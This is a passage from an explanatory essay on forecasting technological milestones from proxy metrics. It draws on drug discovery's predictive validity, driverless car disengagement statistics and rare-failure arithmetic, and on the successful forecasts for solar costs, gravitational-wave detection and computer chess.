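
| Predictive validity | Candidates tested per pick | Average score of a pick | Expected true value | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 3.96 | 1.58 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 400,000 | 4.77 | 1.91 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 3.96 | 1.98 | 10% |

Raising the validity from 0.4 to 0.5 does as much good as the 40-fold increase in testing. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues reach the same result in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. Candidates become rare quickly towards the top of a bell curve, so testing 40 times as many raises the top score by only about 20%. The better test raises the expected true value of the top-scoring candidate by 25%.

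Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, one candidate in ten is good. A single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened, while three tests in a row, each with a validity of 0.6, find one for every 70, and more of the candidates they select fail. A second test can lower the success rate if it mostly repeats the first and poorly predicts results in patients. Agreement between two laboratory tests is therefore weak evidence that either predicts what a drug will do in people.

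These results depend on good candidates being rare, which they are early in drug discovery but much less so by Phase III. The results depend less on assuming a bell curve, since Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and mostly got similar answers.

### Antibiotics, hepatitis C and stroke

In the early 1930s the German scientist Gerhard Domagk probably tested no more than several hundred dyes on infected mice and found Prontosil, the first useful antibacterial drug of its kind. Decades later, after the industry had turned to mass screening, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 campaigns against bacterial proteins, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth trying in people. A compound that blocks an isolated protein may never get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium may pump it out. Domagk tested his dyes in infected mice, so any that cured a mouse had already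 been shown to work against a living infection.

By the formula above, the best of 200 compounds on a test with a validity of 0.8 is about five times as likely to succeed as the best of ten million on a test with a validity of 0.2. But nobody has measured the tests' real validities, and the two searches differed in other ways. The modern teams wanted drugs that worked against many kinds of bacteria, which is harder, and their collections contained many unsuitable chemicals. Scannell and colleagues answer that Domagk's chemicals were limited too, and that companies using methods like his found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s. But the comparison leaves out any small screens of the 1930s that found nothing, since Prontosil is famous because it worked.

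Hepatitis C is a better case, because drugs followed once researchers changed the test. The virus hardly grew in cultured cells, so for years chemists had no practical way to test whether a compound stopped it. In 1999 a team made replicons, shortened viral genomes that copy themselves inside cells. Companies used them to develop the first wave of drugs that attack the virus directly, and those drugs cure most patients quickly.

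Stroke researchers long relied on animal tests that poorly predicted which drugs would work in people. A 2007 review counted at least 883 candidate drugs with some evidence of benefit in animals. Researchers had tried 97 of them on people, and only two clearly worked. For tirilazad, one of the drugs that failed, the median delay between the stroke and the first dose was ten minutes in animal studies and five hours in human trials.

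### How good tests use themselves up

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average validity of the tests in use has fallen over the decades. A good test leads to good drugs, which eventually become cheap generics, and companies then have little reason to keep searching in that field. Laboratory models of stomach acid worked so well that hardly anybody needs them now. Poor tests stay in use because they don't lead to drugs that would make them redundant. Companies have used cell lines grown from tumours for decades, although most cancer drugs still fail in trials.

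If this is right, companies were screening faster with tests that were getting worse at predicting results in people, and a small fall in validity could have cancelled a huge gain in speed. It would also explain why the decline was so steady. But hardly anyone can check it. Companies don't give rejected compounds to patients, so they never learn how many good ones they threw away. Telling a validity of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take hundreds of compounds with known results in people. Scannell also has a commercial interest here, since his consultancy's clients include firms that sell screening and disease models. The model's arithmetic holds regardless, but the historical claim remains a plausible hypothesis.

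The practical lesson needs less evidence. Before treating a faster step as progress toward the milestone, a reader can follow its output downstream and see whether more comes out at the far end. The number of drugs in development worldwide rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, as Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports. Annual approvals only about doubled. (The number in development fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because the firm that counts them changed its data system.)

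### Whether the measure misleads

Economists had doubts about counting approvals before Eroom's law had a name. In *Is the Pharmaceutical Industry in a Productivity Crisis?*, Cockburn (2007) thought the alarm over falling approvals after 1996 was greatly exaggerated. Approvals were unusually high in 1996, probably because new fees had let the FDA hire more reviewers and process applications faster. The count also gives a minor drug the same weight as a major advance and ignores new uses for old drugs. In two of three large drug classes that Cockburn and colleagues studied, 70 to 80% of use was for conditions outside the drug's first approval. Research costs had also risen faster than the raw spending figures showed, because scientists' pay and other inputs had become more expensive.

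The point about 1996 hardly affects a trend that starts in 1950. The others apply, but their effects would have to be enormous to explain a hundredfold fall. If research costs had risen three percentage points a year faster than other prices for 60 years, that would explain a factor of about six. Cockburn discusses a proposal to count each newly approved use of a drug as half a new drug. For that to explain the whole fall, every new drug in 2010 would need about 200 extra uses. Productivity therefore probably fell a lot, though the exact size of the fall means little.

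Profits have also fallen relative to R&D spending, a comparison that doesn't depend on counting drugs. In the early 1960s the industry earned about twice as much as it spent on R&D, according to Scannell, and now it spends more on R&D than it earns.

### The recovery after 2010

Eroom's law was also a trend that people could extend too far. The decline it described stopped around 2010, two years before the paper that named the law came out, and approvals have roughly doubled since. *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, extended the trend as a joke to 2329, when a single new drug would cost more than the world's economic output.

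Scannell attributes much of the recovery to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can build a test that closely resembles the disease and choose patients who have that fault. This fits the idea that better tests matter more than bigger searches. Genetics has helped most with rare diseases and some cancers, so each new drug now suits fewer patients on average. Cockburn argued that counting approvals undervalues better drugs. By the same reasoning, it overvalues drugs that few people can use.

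The cost of developing a drug has not come down. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers the 200 largest drug companies, puts R&D spending at over $3.5 billion per new drug and finds that R&D efficiency has recently stabilised. Using a different method, the consultancy Deloitte estimates $2.67 billion for 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010. It also estimates that the industry's return on R&D was 7.0% in 2025 but only 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, so the financial recovery so far depends largely on one family of medicines.

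### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI now helps choose targets and design compounds. In his essay, Scannell predicted that it would have only a modest near-term effect, because AI had advanced most in chemistry, which rarely held projects back. He also argued that laboratory models that can't identify good drugs won't produce good training data. Some trial results are now available, and they are a better guide than these general arguments.

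The number of AI-discovered molecules in clinical trials rose from one in 2015 to 67 in 2023, according to figures that the contract research company Charles River takes from the journal Drug Discovery Today. That is a doubling every 16 months, but the figures count drugs entering trials, whether or not they succeed. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), who published the count, also found that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs, although with only ten results the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

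This is roughly what we would expect from the model if AI has improved the chemistry more than the choice of target. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to reach the right part of the body, which helps it pass Phase I. Whether it treats the disease depends on whether the researchers were right about the biology, and Phase II is usually the first real test of that. Suppose half of ordinary drugs pass Phase I and 10% reach the market. If the Phase I pass rate rose to 85% and nothing else changed, 17% would reach the market. That improvement would be valuable, but small compared with the gains in design speed.

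The results since then are mixed. In June 2025 Insilico Medicine published a Phase II trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI had helped find both the drug's target and the molecule itself. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, split among four groups, and its main purpose was to check safety. In May 2025 another company, Recursion, dropped a drug that its AI had picked out from images of cells, because longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

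Takeda announced in December 2025 that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Some people count it as an AI drug because its designers relied heavily on computer simulation. Simulation helped them find a better molecule for blocking a protein called TYK2, but trials of an approved drug had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis in people.

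## Allowing for rare failures: driverless cars

Driverless cars had no agreed equivalent of the patient trials a medicine must pass before a company can sell it. People who wanted to know when the cars would arrive often followed the average distance a company's test cars drove before a human took over, which California published every year. At Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, that distance grew 24-fold in five years. Large driverless taxi services still arrived years after the dates companies had promised, and Cruise never built a large service despite having one of the best figures.

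### Miles per disengagement

A disengagement occurs when a test car stops driving itself and the safety driver takes control. California rules dating from 2014 required companies to report these events each year, and the first reports covered the period up to November 2015. The proxy metric was miles driven per disengagement, and the milestone was a taxi service with nobody at the wheel.

The table shows rounded figures for Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016. The figures come mainly from Waymo's own posts, Techwire, Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), and IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022).

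| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Promises and launches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 1,200 | – | Google's project leader aims to have the cars ready within five years |
| 2016 | 5,100 | – | Ford promises driverless ride-hailing cars for 2021 |
| 2017 | 5,600 | 1,300 | General Motors promises a large Cruise service in 2019 |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 5,200 | Waymo opens a small service near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
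| 2019 | 13,200 | 12,200 | Cruise postpones its launch; Tesla promises a million robotaxis in 2020 |
| 2020 | 29,900 | 28,500 | Waymo removes the safety drivers from its Phoenix service |
| 2021 | 8,000 | 41,700 | Waymo carries some public riders in San Francisco, with safety drivers |
| 2022 | 17,000 | 96,000 | Cruise opens driverless rides to the public; Ford closes its driverless venture |

In June 2015 Cruise's cars disengaged more than 500 times per 1,000 miles, or about every two miles, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. By September 2016 the rate had fallen to fewer than 3 per 1,000 miles.

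Waymo's miles per disengagement doubled about every 13 months between 2015 and 2020, a tempting trend to extrapolate. The market research firm IDTechEx called the metric a proxy for safety and an important factor in its forecasts of when driverless vehicles would emerge.

### How many miles are enough

A forecaster needs a threshold to get a date from this curve, and nobody knew what it should be. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. If every disengagement prevented such a crash, a car would need to average about 500,000 miles between disengagements to match them.

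But safety drivers often take over when nothing bad would have happened. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study that found one accident for every 178 disengagements in the first California reports. That ratio doesn't show how many takeovers prevented a crash, but if one in 178 did, the threshold would fall to about 2,800 miles.

At Waymo's pace, going from the lower threshold to the higher one would take about eight years. Waymo passed the lower one in 2016, four years before it ran a public service without safety drivers. None of its figures in the table comes near the higher one.

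### What companies counted and where they drove

Companies had a lot of freedom to decide what to report. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams reported different things. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, some of them purely out of caution. Only 4% of the reports clearly described what had happened, so a reader could rarely tell whether a car had been about to hit a cyclist or had hesitated at a junction.

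The choice of roads mattered too. In 2021 Waymo drove 2.3 million miles in California, nearly four times as many as the year before, but its miles per disengagement fell by almost three quarters. It reported 292 disengagements, when its 2020 rate would have produced about 77. IDTechEx suspected that the extra testing among San Francisco's cyclists and pedestrians was responsible, while Waymo pointed to a new vehicle. Under either explanation, the company had taken on something new. Waymo (2019) had argued that disengagements in new territory were "actually a good thing", because each one exposed a problem to fix.

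A company that cared about its score had a reason to avoid such territory. The law firm Fenwick argued that the reports discouraged safe tests that would produce many disengagements, and noted that some people in the industry accused rivals of switching to easier miles over time to appear to be improving. This would be the causal kind of Goodhart's law, since an easier route raises the score without making the car better.

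Some of the best scores came from very little driving. AutoX, a Chinese company, led the 2021 table with 50,100 miles per disengagement, but it had reported only one disengagement and driven no farther than that. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval for the true figure runs from about 9,000 to 2 million miles.

The companies were inconsistent about the metric. According to the Detroit News, Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt wrote in 2020 that it was "a myth" that disengagements gave a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial use. A year later, another Cruise executive wrote that the company was proud of its improved figure. Waymo (2017) presented its falling disengagement rate as a sign of marked improvement, but Crowe reports that by 2021 the company was saying the rate couldn't predict real-world performance.

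The figures did roughly sort the companies. Robohub wrote in 2019 that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability, with Zoox further behind, and all three later carried passengers without a human driver. Apple averaged about 145 miles per disengagement in 2020 and abandoned its car project in 2024. Like BLEU, the metric could separate good systems from poor ones, but it was much less useful for deciding whether a good system was good enough.

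Disengagement reports also stopped covering the best cars just as they became useful. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies did not have to report disengagements for cars running under a deployment permit. Reported test miles dropped to 4.5 million in 2024, mainly because Waymo moved from testing to regular service, according to the San Francisco transportation authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*. California has since abolished the requirement because disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies now report system failures, stranded cars and hard braking instead.

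### The arithmetic of rare failures

In 2022 Cruise reported nine disengagements in more than 863,000 miles of testing with safety drivers. In the second half of that year, people reported 92 incidents involving Cruise cars to the city of San Francisco, according to Fortune (2023). In June, one car drove over a hose that firefighters were using. By then Cruise was also running cars with nobody inside to take over, so the disengagement rate from its tests with safety drivers left out many of the failures that mattered to the city.

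In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

An average over ordinary driving reveals very little about events like this. Suppose two cars each go 30,000 miles between disengagements. If one in 10,000 of the first car's disengagements prevents a death, then without a safety driver that car would kill someone about once every 300 million miles. If one in 1,000 of the second car's does, it would kill someone about once every 30 million miles. American roads see about one death per 92 million miles, so two cars with the same score could be about three times safer than the average and about three times more dangerous, respectively.

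Finding out which car is which takes a great deal of driving. If serious failures happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, then

chance of no failure in m miles = e^(−r × m)

This chance falls to 5% when r × m is about 3. After a clean record of m miles, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/m. Turned round, the distance needed to show that the rate is below r is

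failure-free miles needed = 3 ÷ r

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars drove 629,000 miles in California in 2020. Even without a death, those miles could only show that Waymo's rate was below about 480 deaths per 100 million miles, some 440 times the human rate.

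A single death during testing raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing a modest improvement on human drivers takes even more driving. If human drivers would cause N deaths over a given distance, the count typically varies by about √N through chance alone. A fleet that is 20% safer would cause 0.2N fewer deaths, which is twice the chance variation only when N reaches 100, after about nine billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

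The formula requires fewer miles for more common failures, only 2.75 million for an event a hundred times as frequent as a death. It also applies only if the software and the roads stay the same. Miles driven before a major update or a move to a snowy city are weaker evidence of safety afterward.

The same calculation is a useful check on any average score, including the success rates of AI agents on long tasks. A reader can divide 3 by the highest rate of the worst failure that people would accept, then compare the result with the number of trials so far. If people would accept a disaster at most once in 10,000 uses, a system needs about 30,000 uses without one to show that it is good enough, however high its average score.

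### The services that arrived

By October 2026 Waymo operated in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It had about 4,000 cars and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone it completed more than 1.5 million driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day. But its cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, so the number of rides is a poor guide to whether the business is profitable (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

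These services have produced the evidence testing could not provide. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025, and they passed 200 million in February 2026.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the main comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers. Kusano and colleagues found that over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, its cars had 80% fewer injury-reported crashes per mile than human drivers and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. They took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and adjusted the human figures for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. A later study of 56.7 million miles split the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

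Another team avoided relying on police reports by using insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared only with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

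Waymo employees took part in both lines of research, and the correction for unreported crashes raises the estimated crash rate for human drivers. But the two methods have different weaknesses and both show large reductions, so Waymo's cars very likely injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the places where Waymo operates.

The evidence on deaths is less certain. At the national rate for human drivers, about two deaths would be expected in 200 million miles, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-nine chance of covering that distance without a death. Waymo's cars have been involved in a few fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. These crashes are still too few to give a reliable rate, and Waymo's cars may not have been at fault.

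### Late, and narrower than promised

Each service still covers a limited area. In September 2026 Waymo's ranged from about 130 square kilometres in Dallas to more than 900 in Phoenix, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). The areas are growing quickly. In late October the company was adding about 650 square kilometres across five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). When it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it admitted riders gradually, although tens of thousands had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

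Regulators can add their own limits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes powers to restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, when public safety requires it. The rules also set training and licensing standards for remote staff, who can send guidance to a car when its software can't determine what to do. That guidance doesn't switch off the self-driving system, so it would not have counted as a disengagement, even though the car needed a person's help.

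Cruise did not deliver the large service it had promised for 2019. Driverless taxis came late for the industry as a whole. Waymo had a small public service in 2020 but did not run large ones in several cities until the mid-2020s. Companies also narrowed the goal, and no car can yet drive itself everywhere, in any weather, with nobody on call. That limit hardly matters to someone who wants a ride across San Francisco, but it matters a great deal to a forecast of when Americans will stop needing driving licences, which they still need despite the optimism of 2015.

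## Comparing with metrics that did deliver

The forecasts for fusion power, clock speeds, machine translation, drug discovery and driverless cars all went wrong in some way, but we can't tell from five failures how often such forecasts fail. People remember these cases because they disappointed somebody. When a forecast comes true, the technology becomes ordinary and hardly anyone recalls the prediction.

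This can greatly distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions from rising metrics and 70 come true. If people still talk about half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they remember 15 failures and 7 successes, so the failure rate looks like 68% instead of 30%. The bias can also favor successes. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that authors who believe in long-range forecasting list predictions that look prescient, while authors who doubt it list ones that failed badly.

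### Building a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how often forecasts of a given kind come true. It is useful only if the person collecting the cases can't choose them by how they turned out. The collector therefore picks the documents first, such as every long-range forecast in one journal over twenty years, and copies out each metric, threshold and date as written. The collector excludes forecasts that lack any of the three, decides how late a milestone may come and still count, and only then looks up what happened.

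In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) set out to verify at least 400 forecasts and test whether the method, subject or time frame affected their accuracy. A large sample matters because if 12 out of only 20 forecasts came true, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate would still run from about 36% to 81%.

In solar power, gravitational waves and chess, the metric did reach its threshold. These cases were also chosen in hindsight, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. But each has a written forecast from before the event, so we can see why the forecast worked.

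### Solar power

A solar module that produced one watt in full sunlight cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents, about 1/2,330 as much. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimates that the price has fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980, halving about every seven years.

Solar prices didn't fall steadily. They rose for a few years in the 2000s because materials became more expensive, and anyone extrapolating from only those years would have predicted that solar power would keep getting more expensive. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted the whole record from 1977 to 2009. They forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The expected error was about a factor of two for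 2020 and more than a factor of five for 2030. The threshold was the price of electricity from coal, the cheapest alternative, at roughly 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Large solar plants produce electricity for about two-thirds of the household cost, so the forecast implies about 2.3 cents for them in 2025. The actual world average was 4.4 cents, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2026), which also reports that costs are levelling off after more than a decade of steep decline. Inflation explains part of the difference, and the result is well within the expected error. Solar power still passed the threshold. New solar plants in 2024 were on average 41% cheaper than the cheapest fossil-fuel option, according to *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025) from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs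 in 2025* reports that the world added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025.

The module price did not reflect the cost of frames, wiring and installation, which did not fall as fast, or the fact that panels produce nothing at night. Energy-Storage.news' *IRENA* puts the 2025 cost of round-the-clock electricity from solar panels and batteries at 5.4 to 8.2 cents, and only for regions with plenty of sun. Solar power spread anyway, because a grid with other power stations can use cheap daytime electricity without storing it. Batteries also got 93% cheaper between 2010 and 2024, according to Enerdata.

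Someone choosing a promising energy technology in the late 1950s could easily have picked the wrong one. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, two years before solar cells had their first practical use, on a satellite. Nuclear electricity has since become two or three times more expensive, and for decades American forecasts underestimated its cost by a factor of about three.

### Gravitational waves

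When two dense stars or black holes spiral together, they send out gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze space. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for these waves with two detectors in the United States. The proxy metric was the distance at which the detectors could pick up a merging pair of neutron stars, the very dense remains of exploded stars. The milestone was the first direct detection of gravitational waves.

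Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010), in *Predictions for the Rates of Compact Binary Coalescences*, derived the threshold from astronomy:

detections per year = mergers per galaxy per year × galaxies within reach

Researchers estimated, from the few neutron-star pairs known in our galaxy, that a galaxy like ours has about 100 neutron-star mergers per million years. The first version of the detectors could reach 33 megaparsecs (about 110 million light-years), which covers the equivalent of about 150 such galaxies. That gives about 0.02 detections a year, or one every 50 years. The upgraded version, due by 2015, was meant to reach 445 megaparsecs, 13.5 times as far. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, it would cover nearly 2,500 times as many galaxies, raising the estimate to about 40 detections a year.

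The merger rate could plausibly have been 100 times lower or ten times higher than estimated, so the forecast for the upgraded detectors ran from 0.4 to 400 detections a year. But because the number of detections grows with the cube of the detectors' range, a thousandfold uncertainty about the rate is only a tenfold uncertainty about the range needed. The planned upgrade was large enough that even the most pessimistic estimate implied a detection every two or three years.

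The upgraded detectors began their first official run on 12 September 2015. Two days later both picked up a signal. Abbott and colleagues calculated in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (2016) that noise would produce a signal like it less than once in 203,000 years. By November 2026 the catalogue held 390 detections, according to *LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA catalog reaches 390 gravitational wave detections* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026).

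The forecast correctly predicted a detection but was less useful about the source. The team had most confidence in its neutron-star estimate, but the first signal came from two black holes of 36 and 29 solar masses, much heavier than the ten solar masses assumed in the calculation. *Prospects for Observing and Localizing Gravitational-Wave Transients* (2013), a planning document that the scientists later updated, gives an expected 0.05 to 1 neutron-star detections for that first four-month run, which produced none.

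The physicists had a design for a better instrument and the money to build it, which American fusion researchers lacked after 1995. Nobody had predicted the improvement by fitting a line to past sensitivity and extending it.

### Chess

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Chess programs choose moves by searching ahead, and in the 1970s programmers noticed that each extra half-move of search added about 200 points to a program's rating.

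In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) used this rule to forecast that a computer would beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Their computer, Deep Thought, examined 750,000 positions a second and had a rating of about 2,600. Its successor was to examine a billion, about 1,300 times as many. Since each extra half-move multiplied the number of positions by about six, the new machine could look four half-moves further ahead and gain 800 points, which would take it to 3,400, or 500 above Kasparov's record. They thought it could beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

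The match was delayed until 1996 because the schedule was too ambitious for a team of three, as Chabris reports in *The Last Human Champion?*. The machine, by then called Deep Blue, examined about 100 million positions a second. By the team's rule it should have been rated around 3,150 and scored nearly five points out of six against Kasparov, but it scored only two. Six games are a small sample, and the software had been crashing about once every four hours, but the rule probably overstated the gain from speed. An improved Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

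Whether this counts as a successful forecast depends on which document is used. The 1990 article gave a date two years ahead, which turned out to be five years too early. In a message titled *Deep Blue* (1997), written the day before the last game of the rematch, the computer scientist Joseph Traub recalled that predictions based on the improvement in machine chess had pointed to the late 1990s, which was right. Someone who collects forecasts by starting from a famous event, without a rule for choosing the document, can record either a hit or a miss.

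The threshold was also less definite than it looked, because one match win doesn't make a machine the stronger player. After the match, Levy (1997) concluded only that Deep Blue belonged among the world's top four. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that the best machine on the Swedish list, which rates commercial programs, did not pass the highest human rating until 2006. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the ratings themselves followed a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018.

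Trends predicted progress better than some experts' intuition did. In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way", and Deep Thought beat one ten months later. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that computers might need a hundred years to beat people at the board game Go, but they took 19. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) quotes Hut's prediction.

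Many people had expected more from chess than a strong chess program. Goethe called the game "the touchstone of the intellect", and early AI researchers hoped that a machine that could play it well would show them how to build one that could think. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and its strength came from chips designed to generate chess moves. The systems that can now hold a conversation or write software came two decades later, from neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. Hsu and colleagues had warned in 1990 that the match would not reveal whether machines can think. The rise in chess ratings correctly predicted Deep Blue's victory but was a poor guide to progress toward general intelligence, which required a great deal that the ratings did not measure.

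### What the successes had in common

In each of these cases, the score that would be good enough was determined by something outside the trend. For solar power it was the price of coal power, for LIGO it was an astronomical calculation, and for chess it was a living player's rating. Nobody had to guess the threshold, whereas people did have to guess it for driverless cars.

That can't be the whole explanation, since fusion researchers also derived their threshold from theory, and more exactly than LIGO's astronomers did. More importantly, LIGO, computer chess and solar power needed little else once their metrics had improved enough. A sensitive enough detector only has to be switched on, because the signals arrive on their own. A chess program needs only a willing opponent. Utilities buy electricity largely on price, so a falling price was most of what solar power needed to spread. A fusion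 plant whose plasma reaches the required triple product still needs a wall that survives, a supply of tritium and a customer.

Choosing a narrower milestone can therefore make a forecast much more likely to be right. People used the same metric to predict that a machine would beat the world chess champion and that machines would think, but there were far fewer gaps between the metric and the first outcome. The narrower forecast is also less interesting, which may be why people so often turn it into a broader one.

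### How well cost trends hold

Nagy and Farmer, with various colleagues, tested trend forecasts on technologies they had not chosen for being famous. Nagy and colleagues gathered every cost record they could find that met a few basic conditions, which gave them 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. They then used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available by some past year, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

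Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, was the best of the six formulas they compared. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was a close second. The two give similar predictions because production usually grew exponentially too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction. Their predictions would diverge if production stopped growing, since only Wright's law then predicts a stall, but few technologies in the data had a large drop in production.

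Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a drift, meaning that each year it moves by the average trend plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. In its simplest form, the typical error of a forecast is

error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the usual size of the yearly shocks. The error is in natural logarithms, so 0.7 means the forecast is wrong by a factor of two. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second comes from not knowing the true trend. The second term is larger when the forecast covers more years than the record.

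Good and bad years tend to cluster, which makes real errors larger than this. Farmer and Lafond corrected for the clustering and calculated a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, using K = 0.15, m = 33 and a trend of −10% a year. The other rows below come from the same corrected formula, with prices per watt in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Middle forecast | Range with a two-in-three chance | Chance of no fall since 2013 |
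| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.64–0.86 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31–0.80 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15–0.62 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05–0.42 | 5% |

As the forecast extends further ahead, the forecaster becomes more certain that the price will fall but less certain how far. For a milestone, the error in the date matters more than the error in the price. By 2030 the typical error is a factor of 2.8, and a price falling 10% a year takes about ten years to fall that far. So a forecast that modules would reach 15 cents in 2030 could easily be wrong by ten years in either direction, even though solar power is one of the most regular trends known.

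The typical error of a forecast ten years ahead is about 50% larger when the record has five yearly changes instead of 33. Across Farmer and Lafond's data, the size of the yearly shocks grew almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. So although a fast metric reaches its threshold sooner, a forecast made ten years ahead is off by about the same number of years whether the metric is fast or slow.

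They checked the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each made from only six years of data. The corrected formula matched the forecast errors well. Some trends in the data broke, but not sharply or often enough to make forecasting useless. Over the longest periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this.

The sample probably makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement over their full record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster partway through one of those records would not have known how it would end. Cost data are also easiest to find for products that stayed on the market.

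### How dated forecasts turned out

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought likely by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists judge these predictions. The panel rated fewer than half as good and timely. In computing and communication about 80% were right, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in computing in 1967. That supports trend forecasting, but Albright proposed the explanation after the results were known, and computing is one field out of nine.

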